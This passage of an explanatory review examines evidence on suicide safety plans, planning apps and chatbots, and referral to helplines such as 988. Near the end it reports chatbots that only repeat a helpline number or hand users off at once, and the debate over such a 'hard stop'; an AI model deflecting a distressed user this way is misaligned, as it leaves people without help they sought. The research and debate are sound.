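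None of these studies was large enough to show whether safety planning prevents deaths by suicide. Only three of Weinstock's participants are known to have died by suicide, although the manner of ten other deaths remained undetermined. In *Is the Veterans Affairs Suicide Prevention in Emergency Department Intervention*, Dams, Kinnard and colleagues (2025) examined the records of a far larger group, veterans whom emergency departments had identified as at risk. Of these, 7,024 went home after the visit. Safety planning was associated with 26% lower odds of dying from any cause within a year. The team did not examine suicide separately, and patients who were well enough to make a plan may have been healthier to begin with.

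### Evidence in children and adolescents

Hospitals now widely use safety plans with teenagers, though the evidence is much weaker. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) found ten studies, all from the United States, and could pool five of them. It found no benefit for suicidal thoughts, suicidal behaviour, attempts or return visits to hospital.

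They go too far, though, in suggesting that safety plans do not work for adolescents in crisis. Their pooled risk ratio for attempts was 1.03, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 8.88. The true effect could be anything from an 88% reduction in risk to a nearly ninefold increase, so the studies provide almost no evidence about attempts. Several of the studies were small pilots, and in some the comparison group also did some safety planning. The estimate for suicidal thoughts was more precise and close to zero, at about a tenth of a standard deviation.

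Safety plans might plausibly work less well at 15 than at 40. Albaum and colleagues note that conflict with other people more often triggers a teenager's suicide attempt, and the standard plan may not address it. If the conflict is with a parent, steps 4 and 6 may both depend on that parent. Most of the studies involved parents, but in such different ways that nobody can tell whether it helped.

A larger trial could help settle this. *Safety planning and transdiagnostic cognitive behavioral therapy for adolescent suicide prevention*, a protocol published in July 2025, describes a cluster-randomised trial in Mozambique that would also extend the evidence beyond rich countries. The protocol describes safety planning as already shown to work for adolescents in high-income countries, which Albaum's results do not support. The trial combines safety planning with a course of therapy, so a good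 result would not show which of the two had helped.

### The plan, the phone calls and the relationship

Much of the adult evidence has the same problem. Patients in Stanley's study got a written safety plan, an attentive conversation and calls from someone who asked how things were going, and any of these might have prevented an attempt.

*ReachCare Mobile Apps for Patients Experiencing Suicidality in the Emergency Department* reports that patients in ED-SAFE, an earlier emergency department study, filled in a paper plan by themselves, and counsellors then phoned them and a family member over the following 12 months. Psychiatric News' *Emergency Department Intervention May Reduce Suicide Attempts in At-Risk Patients* (2017) reports that about 20% fewer patients attempted suicide than under usual care, and that total attempts fell by about 30%. The calls seem more likely than the plan to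 have caused this, particularly since people may barely remember a plan they complete alone. In one study that Moscardini and colleagues cite, only 37.4% of such patients later recalled receiving one.

Other results suggest that the planning itself helps. All the soldiers in Bryan's study saw a clinician, so talking to someone can't by itself explain the difference between the plan and the contract. Foster and colleagues also describe a randomised trial in eight emergency departments that expanded screening and safety planning, after which suicides and suicide-related healthcare visits fell by 43%. But the departments changed both at once, so the fall may not be due to planning alone.

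Weinstock's clinicians aimed for at least four calls per person, but participants received an average of 2.4 and only 27% completed four, so a long series of calls may not be necessary. The method appears to work in this population, but nobody yet knows how. The researchers had expected planning to work by getting people into treatment, improving their ability to cope with suicidal thoughts and giving them a stronger sense of belonging. None of these differed significantly between the groups, and together they accounted for only about a tenth of the effect.

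To separate the effects of the plan and the calls, researchers would have to compare four groups: plan and calls, plan only, calls only, and neither. Many new studies still test several components together. *Enhanced psychosocial assessment and rapid follow-up care*, a British pilot trial from 2025, combines a fuller assessment, a safety plan and follow-up contact. *Comparison of crisis response planning and treatment as usual* (2024) describes a US military trial that comes closer to isolating the plan. Researchers will follow suicidal service members for a year and compare those whose clinicians were trained in crisis response planning with those whose clinicians were not.

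The Collaborative Assessment and Management of Suicidality (CAMS), developed by the psychologist David Jobes, relies more on the relationship between clinician and patient, who sit side by side and work out together what makes the patient want to die. They write a plan for getting through crises, then spend further sessions treating the problems they identified. The plan would look familiar to Daniel. *A Standard Protocol for the Clinical Management of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* finds the same core steps in CAMS plans, safety plans and crisis response plans: recognising that a crisis has begun, managing it alone at first, and then turning to other people.

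In 2021 Joshua Swift and colleagues pooled nine studies of CAMS. CAMS reduced suicidal thoughts by about a quarter of a standard deviation more than the alternatives did, but made no significant difference to suicide attempts. Nuij found nearly the reverse for safety planning. This may be because CAMS gradually weakens the reasons for wanting to die, while a safety plan helps when those reasons are still there. Attempts may also have been too rare in the CAMS studies for a difference to show.

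### How patients experience it

*The experiences of consumers, clinicians and support persons* (O'Connor, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) combines ten qualitative studies involving 243 people. Nearly half were clinicians or other staff, and most of the patients were US veterans, so the evidence about patients in general is limited. Many patients valued learning to spot a crisis early. One veteran, who rated his distress out of 10, had learned to act at 4, 5 or 6 instead of waiting for 8 or 9.

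Patients in one of the studies seemed to care less about what the first plan contained than about how the clinician worked with them. Staff said much the same, and warned colleagues against treating the plan as a duty-of-care task, completed to protect the service. Several blamed a lack of time. A clinician with half an hour to review medication, check test results and arrange follow-up can fill in the plan's six boxes, but will struggle to have the conversation the plan is meant to support.

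Stanley and Brown want a safety plan to be in the patient's own words, but a plan can easily become a form. In the worksheet in *Safety Planning*, which a US hospital system gives to psychiatric patients before discharge, patients circle the activities that apply to them from a printed list of healthy ones, such as going for a walk or drinking water. The worksheet also includes a question about what might prevent them from following the plan. According to Moscardini and colleagues, a good plan is also detailed, naming the book the person will read, for example, instead of just listing "read". Veterans with better plans have had fewer psychiatric hospital stays, although clinicians who write careful plans may also give better care in other ways.

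Many hospitals do not offer all six steps. In a survey of 513 emergency department nursing directors that Foster and colleagues cite, only 15% said that their department routinely provided every recommended element. The most common element, at 79%, was a list of professionals or agencies to contact. Giving a patient only that list is a cold referral, even if it is called a safety plan. Moscardini and colleagues surveyed 119 people who make safety plans with patients, most of them in mental health services, and found more complete safety planning. Even so, respondents rehearsed the plan with the patient less than half the time.

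Some patients see no point in the plan. One veteran told researchers he hadn't kept his, because calling somebody when you feel suicidal is common sense. Others find it painful. For a parent separated from a child, writing down that separation as a warning sign set off the urges the plan was supposed to contain. For people with no one to name at steps 3 and 4, the form may mainly be a reminder of that. Relatives who know about the plan can notice trouble early, but some become overbearing or pass on private details.

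The most serious complaint is that the plan can fail when the crisis is at its worst. Patients described tunnel vision in which they could think only of suicide, and a suggestion to take a walk seemed impossible or even insulting. O'Connor and colleagues conclude that this makes means safety especially important. Steps 2 to 5 require Daniel to act while he is in crisis, but once his brother has taken the means away, step 6 protects him even if he never looks at the plan.

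## Safety planning by app or chatbot

Software can prompt Daniel to write most of his safety plan at any hour, since most of it is a list, but it can't remove something dangerous from his flat. Researchers have found that suicidal people are willing to make a plan on a screen, and that the written plans look about as good as those made with a clinician. No study has yet shown that a plan made with a chatbot reduces suicide attempts.

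### The six steps without a helper

*ReachCare Mobile Apps for Patients Experiencing Suicidality in the Emergency Department* describes a test of an app that prompts patients for each step of a safety plan in turn. Eleven people used it to write real plans rather than filler, and the researchers counted how many of the available lines they completed.

| Step | Lines completed |
|---|---|
| 1. Warning signs | 93% |
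| 2. Things I can do alone | 97% |
| 3. People and places that distract me | 90% |
| 4. People I can ask for help | 73% |
| 5. Professionals | 43% |
| 6. Safer surroundings | 85% |

A completed line in a safety plan isn't necessarily useful. Daniel might type "can't sleep" as a warning sign, but that is true of many nights when he is in no danger. A clinician who had heard the story of his last crisis would ask what he was thinking as he lay awake, and might learn that it was "they'd manage fine without me", a thought he can recognise next time. Unlike a form, a language model can generate that follow-up question, and if Daniel has already spent an hour describing that night in the conversation, it can use his account to do so.

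In a few seconds, a model can suggest twenty activities for someone to do alone, but a tired person may accept the first three just to finish the plan. Boudreaux, Brown and colleagues (2017) built an early web-based planner that offered multiple-choice answers for some steps. In *Computer Administered Safety Planning for Individuals at Risk for Suicide*, they warn that such lists may steer people towards options that don't suit them.

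The people listed in the plan are harder for software to handle. It can store Tom's number and dial it, but it can't tell whether Tom exists, whether he answers his phone at night, or whether Daniel has just argued with him. A clinician may not know either, but can notice Daniel hesitate over the name and, with his permission, call Tom from the clinic. A chatbot that reads only text can't hear that hesitation. It can ask Daniel how Tom would react, but it can't check the answer.

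Participants in Boudreaux's study skipped the safety plan's line for people to confide in more often than any other step, partly because the instructions were confusing and partly because some had no one they felt able to tell. The team rewrote the instructions and added a "skip or does not apply" option. They also want a clinician to go over any skipped step with the patient and look for alternatives. A chatbot could do some of that, but because it is available at 3 a.m. and never seems burdened, a lonely user may well name it instead of a friend, leaving the plan with nobody who could come in person.

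The gap at step 5 should be the simplest to close. One of Boudreaux's participants left the step blank because they had no doctor and didn't know the address of the nearest emergency department. Software that has a user's approximate location can look up the address, but it still has to prompt the user to say whether they would be willing to go there.

At step 6, software can ask who could remove anything dangerous and for how long, but it can't see the room or check that anyone did it. It's also unclear when to ask. Stanley and Brown's original method leaves means safety until last, but Boudreaux's planner, which they helped design, puts it first because it matters as soon as a patient leaves hospital. Boudreaux's study didn't compare the two orders. A chatbot user can leave at any moment, which is a reason to raise means safety early, but an abrupt question about it may make them leave.

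A chatbot could also ask the following week whether the plan helped, as a clinician would by telephone. If Daniel replies, it could change the parts that didn't help. A more capable model would ask better questions, but it still couldn't know what he had left out.

### Plans made on a screen in hospital

Boudreaux's team tested their planner with 30 psychiatric emergency patients who had recently had active suicidal thoughts. All produced a plan, and 20 completed all six steps. The average intensity of their suicidal thoughts fell from 5.1 to 4.5 out of 10, though the researchers had worried that planning alone might increase it. Patients also felt slightly better able to cope, but that change was only borderline significant. The study had no comparison group, so the improvement could have come from being in hospital.

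A research assistant also sat with the patients while they used the computer, and 12 of the 30 had some difficulty with basics such as the keyboard or mousepad. Boudreaux and colleagues state that they intended the planner to produce a first draft for a clinician to review, not to stand alone.

*Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality* (2023) reports a more direct test, a small randomised trial of ReachCare, the app behind the table above. The researchers assigned 47 emergency patients to make a plan with a clinician in person, with a clinician working remotely, or by themselves on a tablet. The tablet's chatbot-style interface showed set questions, and the patient typed the answers.

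| | Tablet alone | Clinician in person | Clinician working remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time (median) | 15 minutes | 38 minutes | 42.5 minutes |
| Typical plan quality, out of 38 (median) | 30 | 30 | 28 |

Patients found all three versions about equally acceptable. As in the earlier test, the tablet seemed to do better at solitary coping and the clinicians at listing professionals, but neither difference was statistically significant. With about 16 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference in quality.

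The quality score is also limited to whether each line of a plan had content and whether that content was specific enough. A rater who didn't know how each plan had been made gave every line 0, 1 or 2 points on that basis. A line naming a brother could earn 2 points whether he would come at once or hang up. The researchers did not measure suicide attempts, and most of the patients were in hospital involuntarily, so staff were nearby however well the tablet worked.

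Another hospital app, Jaspr Health, used what its developers call an AI-powered chatbot. According to *Using a Tablet-Based App to Deliver Evidence-Based Practices for Suicidal Patients*, all 14 emergency patients who received it made a crisis plan, and 12 went through advice on means safety. They chose to spend a median of 85 minutes with the app. That is an encouraging sign of people's patience with such a tool, though someone waiting in an emergency department has little else to do, unlike someone at home with internet access.

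### What the shorter conversation may leave out

The ReachCare tablet saved more than 20 minutes per patient. Whether that is a gain depends on what the clinicians were doing with the time, and *Collaboration matters*, a trial by Lohani, Bryan and colleagues (2024), offers some evidence. They recruited 82 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt and worked with them entirely online. Half told a clinician the story of their latest crisis, and the other half answered the Columbia scale's questions. In each half, some then filled in a safety plan themselves and others wrote a crisis response plan with the clinician. Phone surveys tracked their suicidal thoughts for two weeks before and two weeks after the session.

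Suicidal thoughts eased in all four groups, but more in the two where people told their story (by 0.26 and 0.19 standard deviations) than in the two where they answered structured questions (0.12 and 0.09). Writing the plan jointly made no clear difference. The effects were small, only 66 people finished the study, and the researchers did not measure suicide attempts. Even people who filled in the form themselves had a clinician to explain it and go through it with them afterwards.

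Still, the result is a problem for most planning apps, which go straight to the boxes to fill in. Unlike a form, a language model can invite someone to tell the story in their own words and ask what happened next. Nobody has tested whether telling it to a machine has the same effect. A developer who builds a planning tool into a chatbot would do well to start with the story anyway, since it takes only time and the answers make the rest of the plan more specific.

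### Trials of planning apps

Many apps keep a safety plan on the user's phone, where it is harder to lose than a sheet of paper. There is little evidence that these apps prevent suicidal thoughts or behavior. *Translating Suicide Safety Planning Components Into the Design of mHealth App Features*, a systematic review, found that only 4 of 14 small pilot studies looked at suicide-related outcomes, with between 3 and 22 participants each. Melia and colleagues describe an earlier review of suicide prevention apps in general, which found that none significantly reduced suicidal thoughts compared with a control group.

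Two trials should have provided better evidence. Andreasson, Krogh and colleagues (2017) published the design of a Danish trial, *MYPLAN*, that would compare an app with a paper plan. A later conference abstract, also called *MYPLAN*, reports that the team enrolled 365 of a planned 546 people, and that only 183 answered the 12-month questionnaire. Results were to be presented at the conference, but the team does not appear to have published them in full. Melia's team planned a similar Irish trial of an app called SafePlan, with 80 people aged 16 to 35, and expected to submit a paper by April 2025. Those results don't seem to have been published either.

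*Increasing Safety Plan Use and Reducing Suicidal Ideation Among Emerging Adults* reports results from a pilot in which young adults made a safety plan and some also received an app called STARS. At four months, 2 of the 25 people with the app reported suicidal behaviour, compared with 1 of the 28 without it. At six months, none of the 28 with the app did, compared with 2 of the 29 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants opened their plans about 15 times on average. Those who opened them more often had larger falls in suicidal thoughts over the first two months, but they may just have been more motivated.

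Adding an app to human help has not always made a difference. *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* describes a study in which young people who received an app called BRITE on top of a brief intervention had no fewer suicidal thoughts than those who received the intervention alone. A larger trial, with 266 psychiatric inpatients, tested an app that delivers a whole course of therapy. The main result was not significant, although a subgroup made fewer repeat attempts. The headline of HealthDay's report on the trial, *Suicide-Specific Therapy App Effectively Cuts Suicidal Behavior in High-Risk Inpatients* (2025), is therefore more confident than the results support.

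Most of these trials test whether an app is better than paper once a professional has helped with the plan, which is a useful comparison for a clinic but the wrong one for a chatbot developer. Someone typing to a chatbot at night might otherwise have no plan at all, and even a mediocre plan could be an improvement. *Electronic, Self-Guided Safety Plan in Adolescents* registers a trial that comes much closer to this situation. The trial aims to recruit about 300 Americans aged 13 to 17 online, all with recent or repeated suicidal thoughts. Some will get a fully self-guided electronic plan, while the others will wait for theirs until the end of the study.

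### The Ohio State pilot

Gorka, Fuller and colleagues (2026) tested crisis response planning by chat in *Feasibility Trial of a Single Session of Crisis Response Planning*. They randomly assigned 51 adolescents with recent suicidal thoughts to make a plan by chat, make one in person, or fill in a safety plan themselves online. In the chat group, a trained therapist typed to the teenager through a telehealth service, according to Ohio State University's registry entry for the trial, which has the same title. Even participants in the self-guided group first had an interview with a therapist, then spent about ten minutes on the worksheet. A press release from Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) refers to a "chat-based program", which a reader could easily take to mean a chatbot.

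Two weeks later, about 40% of participants no longer reported suicidal thoughts in the past week, with no difference between the groups. The severity of suicidal thoughts fell in the chat and self-guided groups but not in the in-person group. With about 17 people per group, that difference may be due to chance, and since everyone got some help, nobody can tell how many would have improved without it. According to the press release, the teenagers who planned by chat were more satisfied and more likely to use their plans than those seen in person.

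The pilot suggests that a typed conversation can be used for this kind of planning, and that some teenagers prefer it. It offers no evidence about replacing the therapist with a machine, or about means safety, which crisis response plans leave out. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, concludes that larger text services staffed by people reduce young people's distress in the short term, but that there is too little evidence to show that they reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

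### Language models

On their own, language models have often given patients a crisis line number without helping them make a safety plan. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) catalogues errors that models made when talking to patients. In one, the model identified a suicide risk and suggested a crisis line, but offered no structured plan. In another, the model mentioned a hotline to a patient with moderately severe depression, but did no further safety planning.

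Instructing a model to do more doesn't necessarily produce a safety plan. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) includes instructions for replying to people at elevated risk. Under these instructions, the model should respond warmly to what the person has said, ask about suicidal thoughts, give the crisis line and emergency numbers, and encourage them to contact someone they trust or a professional. It may add "one simple, brief coping step", such as a grounding exercise in which the person names things they can see, touch and hear.

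That reply includes parts of steps 2, 4 and 5. It leaves out warning signs, people who could provide distraction, and means safety, and its coping step is the same for everyone, whereas Daniel's would be walking the dog to the canal. It is reasonable as a first reply, because someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts doesn't need a six-part form. The gaps become a weakness if the conversation continues for an hour and the model doesn't fill any of them.

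The same instructions forbid the model to claim that it has contacted or will contact anyone, or to promise confidentiality or any particular outcome. The rule against claiming contact is especially important for a chatbot that helps with planning, because if Daniel believes the chatbot has told Tom, he may not tell Tom himself.

Models can also check existing safety plans. *New Paper* (Vurgun, 2026) summarises a study in which three language models scored 266 written plans from New York clinics on four of their parts, including warning signs and safer surroundings. Compared with human experts' scores, LLaMA 3 and o3-mini did better overall than GPT-4, though no model was best at every part. All three models are now old. A chatbot could check a plan in the same way during a conversation and ask for detail when an entry is vague. But a model is no better able than a human rater to tell from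 a plan whether the people listed in it will answer the phone.

A safety plan also has to be easy to reach. Knysh and Pohrebniak (2026), in *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, scored the crisis features of six AI mental health apps, including whether they offered safety planning and let users add personal contacts. The average was 24.9 out of 65, and no app reached the "good" range. Several apps buried crisis resources inside the conversation or sent users to outside websites through broken links. Even Wysa, which scored highest, had gaps when the phone was offline. Knysh and Pohrebniak did some of the scoring themselves, and Pohrebniak works for Elomia Health, which makes an AI mental health product. The exact scores therefore deserve some caution, though the broken links are easier to verify. A plan saved only in old chat history is also hard to reach, so a chatbot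 should at least help the user save a copy outside the app.

### Claude's digital safety plan

Anthropic has kept safety plans separate from its chatbot, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a detection system separate from Claude may show a banner when a conversation touches on suicide, self-harm or emotional distress. The banner can offer helplines or a link to a safety plan tool run by Koko, a nonprofit that makes free mental health tools. ThroughLine, which maintains a worldwide helpline directory, supplies the listings. Both organisations helped write the guidance.

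Koko's tool guides the user step by step through a safety plan covering warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact and safer surroundings. It is available in nine languages and takes about five minutes, a third of the time patients spent on the ReachCare tablet and a small fraction of the length of a session with a clinician. Anthropic says the plan is best made when a person feels steadier and is not a substitute for crisis support, though someone can also work on it while waiting to get through to a helpline.

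The user doesn't need an account, and Anthropic sends Koko nothing about them or their conversations. People who fear that a disclosure will lead others to act have good reason to like this arrangement. The drawback is that Koko's tool has no information about Daniel's crisis when it presents its questions, even though he may have just told Claude the whole story.

Anthropic's page reports no results for the tool. Koko has taken part in a randomised trial before, but that trial, reported in Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock's *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, tested a way to get more people to use crisis services, not a safety plan. Anthropic also describes no way for the finished plan to get back to Claude. If Daniel returns the following week and says he is lying awake again, Claude won't know he has a plan unless he mentions it. He could paste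 the plan into the chat, and Claude could then help him follow or improve it, but he would be giving Anthropic the names and private details that the separate tool let him keep to himself.

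## Referral to helplines

A helpline number on a chatbot's screen helps only if the user contacts the helpline and the conversation there does some good. Callers tend to feel better by the end of a call. Getting people to make contact is harder, because most people who see a number don't seem to use it.

### From the screen to a counsellor

A chatbot can refer American users to 988, a free crisis line. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) describes a network of more than 200 local centres that take calls, texts and chats. Some users will first hear of 988 from the chatbot. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* (Ueda, Heflin and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 22% of 1,894 surveyed adults aged 18 to 50 had heard of it. After receiving basic information about the line, 72% said they would be willing to use it, but people with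 suicidal thoughts were much less willing than the rest.

Showing a helpline number solves the easiest problem, which is not knowing that the line exists. Other surveys suggest that this problem is also shrinking. NAMI/Ipsos' *Summer 2026 988 Spotlight* (2026), a poll of 2,046 adults for the National Alliance on Mental Illness, found that 74% had at least heard of 988, while 3% said they had contacted it in a crisis of their own. NORC's *After 3 years 988 suicide crisis lifeline still largely unknown* reports that about half of US adults say they would call or text the line if they were thinking about suicide. But Wise (2026), in *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?*, reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use it.

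Many people who might need a helpline don't think it is meant for them. Every month, about 3,800 people take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. About 70% score as severe, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) asked hesitant visitors with severe scores what held them back. The most common answer, from 27% of the 772 who finished the study, was that their problems weren't serious enough. Another 21% didn't think the helpline could help, and 19% were scared to talk about their feelings.

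Others don't want that kind of conversation. Koko, which now makes the safety plan tool that Anthropic links to, used to run an app where people supported one another by text. When Jaroszewski and colleagues asked Koko users in apparent crisis why they were unlikely to use a crisis service, 53% chose "I just want to chat", 43% did not want anyone to call the police, and 31% felt their thoughts were too intense. Some who wanted to chat may have meant with a peer, which a helpline can't easily offer. But others may dislike the telephone, and a chatbot that tells them to "call 988" without mentioning that they can also text or chat online needlessly puts them off.

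Many people fear what a helpline call might lead to, even if they have never needed to make one. In the NAMI/Ipsos poll, 52% of adults said they would be concerned about police coming to their location (69% among LGBTQ+ respondents), 49% about the call not staying private, and 48% about being forced to go to hospital. The most common concern, at 54%, was being charged for services they couldn't afford. A chatbot can truthfully reply that contacting 988 is free, but an ambulance or a night in hospital may not be, and people may be worried about those charges.

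Someone who does contact 988 may still have to wait. Of the poll's 189 respondents who had contacted 988, or knew someone who had, 13% said it was hard to reach a person and 17% said it was hard to avoid a long wait. About three in four centres reported staff shortages in a 2025 survey that KFF cites. When nobody at a local centre answers, the call goes to a national backup centre, where counsellors may know less about services near the caller.

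A disappointing call can also put someone off the next one. Three-quarters of those 189 respondents said that they or the person they knew had got the help they needed, but 10% said they had not and 12% weren't sure. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. About 25 had used a helpline before, and only three of them said they would often or always be likely to use one again. They had all chosen a chatbot, so they probably liked helplines less than most callers do.

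Changes to the 988 helpline can leave a chatbot's advice out of date. In July 2025 the US government closed the helpline's option for LGBTQ+ young people, which had received about a tenth of all contacts. The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention welcomed its return in October 2026 (Gebbia, 2026, *AFSP Statement by Bob Gebbia, CEO, on Restoration of Specialized 988 Support*). A model trained on information from between those dates may still tell a teenager that the option doesn't exist.

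### What helplines achieve

Madelyn Gould of Columbia University has led much of the research on callers. In a 2007 study of 1,085 suicidal callers to eight US centres, her team found that callers became significantly less suicidal during the call. Among the 380 callers the team reached again over the next few weeks, hopelessness and psychological pain had eased further. These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the calls were responsible, since people tend to call when they feel worst and might have improved anyway. The two-thirds whom the team didn't reach may also have fared worse.

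In a conventional trial, researchers would have to turn away some suicidal callers at random, which no ethics committee would allow. Many helplines are also anonymous, so researchers can't find out what happened to callers afterwards. And deaths are rare enough that a trial would need an enormous sample. If a helpline could reduce suicides within a year from 10 to 8 in every 10,000 callers, researchers would need about 350,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

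Researchers can more easily test how counsellors handle a call. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* includes a study in which Gould's team monitored 1,507 calls to the US line that became 988, as its centres introduced the ASIST training course. By the end of the call, callers were more likely to feel less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful if their counsellor had taken the course.

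Gould's study compared trained counsellors with untrained ones, not callers with non-callers, so that finding is easy to overstate. In *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026), a spokesperson for the agency that funds 988 uses almost the same words about callers in general.

Many callers also do not use the care they are referred to. In another of Gould's studies, which followed up 376 callers, 44% of the suicidal and other crisis callers who had been referred to mental health care went on to use it. Money, practical obstacles and their own attitudes to treatment kept others away. A chatbot that refers someone to a helpline is therefore often making the first of several referrals, and more than half of people may not follow through on a later one, even though a trained human makes it.

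### Deaths since the launch of 988

The strongest evidence that 988 saves lives comes from death records. In an April 2026 *JAMA* study, Vishal Patel and colleagues used the trend in suicides since 1999 to project how many people aged 15 to 34 would die by suicide between July 2022, when 988 launched, and December 2024. According to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026), the projection was 39,901 deaths and the actual number was 35,529, which is 11% lower.

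The projection can't show why deaths were lower than projected, so Patel's team made several comparisons. In England, which did not launch a comparable line in that period, suicides among young people did not fall in the same way. Among Americans aged 65 and over, who use 988 less, deaths were only 4.5% below projection. The team also compared the ten states where answered calls had risen most with the ten where they had risen least.

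| | Rise in answered calls | Suicide deaths at 15 to 34, compared with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Ten states with the largest rise | 146% | 18.2% lower |
| Ten states with the smallest rise | 24% | 10.6% lower |

The gap between the two groups fits with 988 having prevented deaths. The second row is harder to explain this way, because deaths there fell almost as far below projection as in the country as a whole, with only a modest rise in calls. If the relationship between calls and deaths were a straight line through these two points, deaths would have been about 9% below projection even in a state where calls hadn't risen. On that rough estimate, most of the national shortfall in deaths had some other cause. The estimate may understate 988's effect because it leaves out texts and chats, which young people may prefer.

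States that promoted 988 may also have done more to prevent suicide in other ways, as the mental health policy researcher Michiko Ueda-Ballmer points out in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*. Contacts to 988 continued to rise in 2025, but deaths did not keep falling. KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reports nearly 250 more suicides across all ages that year than in 2024.

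The helpline probably helps people who reach it and may have prevented a substantial number of deaths, which is reason enough for a chatbot to recommend it. But all of this evidence concerns people contacting the helpline, so it doesn't show that displaying the number has the same benefit.

### Experiments on the referral itself

Jaroszewski and colleagues tested whether an app could do more than display a list of crisis services. Software and human moderators identified 1,580 Koko users whose posts suggested a crisis, and all of them saw the list. The app also asked half of them, chosen at random, "how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Those who said they weren't likely to could tap on an objection and read a short reply. Users who were afraid of the police, for instance, read that helplines send emergency services without consent in less than 1% of cases. Those who said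 they were very likely to use a service skipped this step, because the researchers thought it unethical to delay them.

Van der Burgt and colleagues later tried a similar approach on the Dutch helpline's website. Their replies included quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. The two trials had different results.

| | Jaroszewski and colleagues | Van der Burgt and colleagues |
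|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Saw a list of services | Said how likely they were to make contact and what held them back, then read general advice |
| Test group | Saw the same list, said how likely they were to use it, then could read replies to their objections | Answered the same questions as the comparison group, then read a reply to their own objection |
| Measure | Said hours later that they had used a crisis service | Clicked the link to the helpline at the end |
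| Comparison group's result | 39.8% | 35.7% |
| Test group's result | 48.9% | 33.1% |

The difference was statistically significant in the Koko trial but not in the Dutch trial. Dutch participants who got the tailored reply said afterwards that they were more likely to contact the helpline at some point, but the helpline is anonymous, so nobody knows whether they did.

The Koko percentages look high partly because they cover only the 41% of users who answered the follow-up questions. If everyone who didn't answer had used no service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person using a service for every 23 who got the additional messages. The researchers also relied on users' own reports of what they had done, and one of the researchers, Robert Morris, was a co-founder of Koko.

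The results may differ because asking people whether they will use a service, and what might stop them, matters more than answering their objections. Only the test group in the Koko trial had to say how likely they were to use a service, whereas both groups in the Dutch trial had to think about contacting the helpline and what was stopping them. In the Koko trial, which objection users read about and how many they explored made no detectable difference to whether they used a service. About a third of each Dutch group clicked the link, whereas fewer than 10% of ordinary test-takers go on to the contact page. This explanation is only a guess, because people who volunteer for a study and finish it are hardly typical, but it would be easy to test. A chatbot that has just given a helpline number could ask, "Do you think you'll contact them?" and then, "What might get in the way?"

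A language model could also respond to objections that weren't on a menu, but its answers would have to be accurate. It would be false to tell a frightened user that helplines never send the police, and if the police then came, that user might not trust a helpline or a chatbot again.

The Koko trial also offers a reason to leave the helpline number visible when a user denies being in danger. Among users who told the app it had misjudged them and who answered the follow-up questions, 41% said they had used a crisis service within hours.

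Jessica Schleider's research group has tried offering people immediate help. Ajmani and colleagues describe a study by Dobias and colleagues that offered a brief self-help exercise to Tumblr users who had searched for terms such as "suicide" or "self-harm". The exercise reduced self-hatred. This is far from evidence that it reduces suicide attempts, but it gives at least some help to people who ignore the helpline.

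A warm handoff would remove more of the obstacles. With the user's permission, a chatbot could open a chat with a helpline in the same window, pass on a short summary so that the user didn't have to start again, and keep talking until a counsellor replied. The user wouldn't have to find the number or make a phone call. The evidence that Saltz and Leibowicz cite for warm handoffs comes from human services, and no published trial appears to have tested one from a chatbot to a helpline. A warm handoff would also do little for people whose main fear is the police, and some might be more afraid if a company passed on what they had written.

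### The dispute over the hard stop

Defenders of the hard stop think a chatbot should hand the user over to a helpline as soon as they mention suicide. They cite the lack of evidence that talking to a chatbot prevents suicide attempts. They also argue that every further message adds to the risk of the model saying something harmful, and that a lonely user may keep talking to it instead of contacting a person. A clinician interviewed by Ajmani and colleagues shared part of this worry, and wanted chatbots to offer suitable public resources "rather than trying to solve the problem itself or roleplay a therapist".

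Critics reply that being given only a helpline number can feel like a rejection, especially to someone who already feels like a burden. Ajmani's respondents had often turned to a chatbot because they did not want to talk to a person. One third feared judgement, and about a quarter didn't want to burden anyone. None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot repeatedly suggested it. One said they got frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to sleep.

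This survey is weaker evidence against referral than it may seem. Only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts, and others were distressed about a break-up or a family argument, for which a suicide helpline may not have seemed the obvious choice. The sample is also small. Even if all 53 respondents had seen a helpline number and 5% of such people generally call, there would be about a 1 in 15 chance that none of them would have called.

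The survey suggests that a hard stop could interrupt conversations that help some users. After the conversation, 22% of respondents used a coping technique that the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Most respondents (79%) were satisfied with the chatbot, but people whom a chatbot had badly harmed would have been less likely to answer the survey. Several of the researchers also work for Microsoft, which makes its own chatbot.

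A chatbot can withdraw from a user without refusing to continue the conversation. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. With each message, the client disclosed another risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. The clinicians then recorded whether the model had acknowledged the danger, shown empathy, encouraged the client to seek help, named a specific resource and invited the client to say more.

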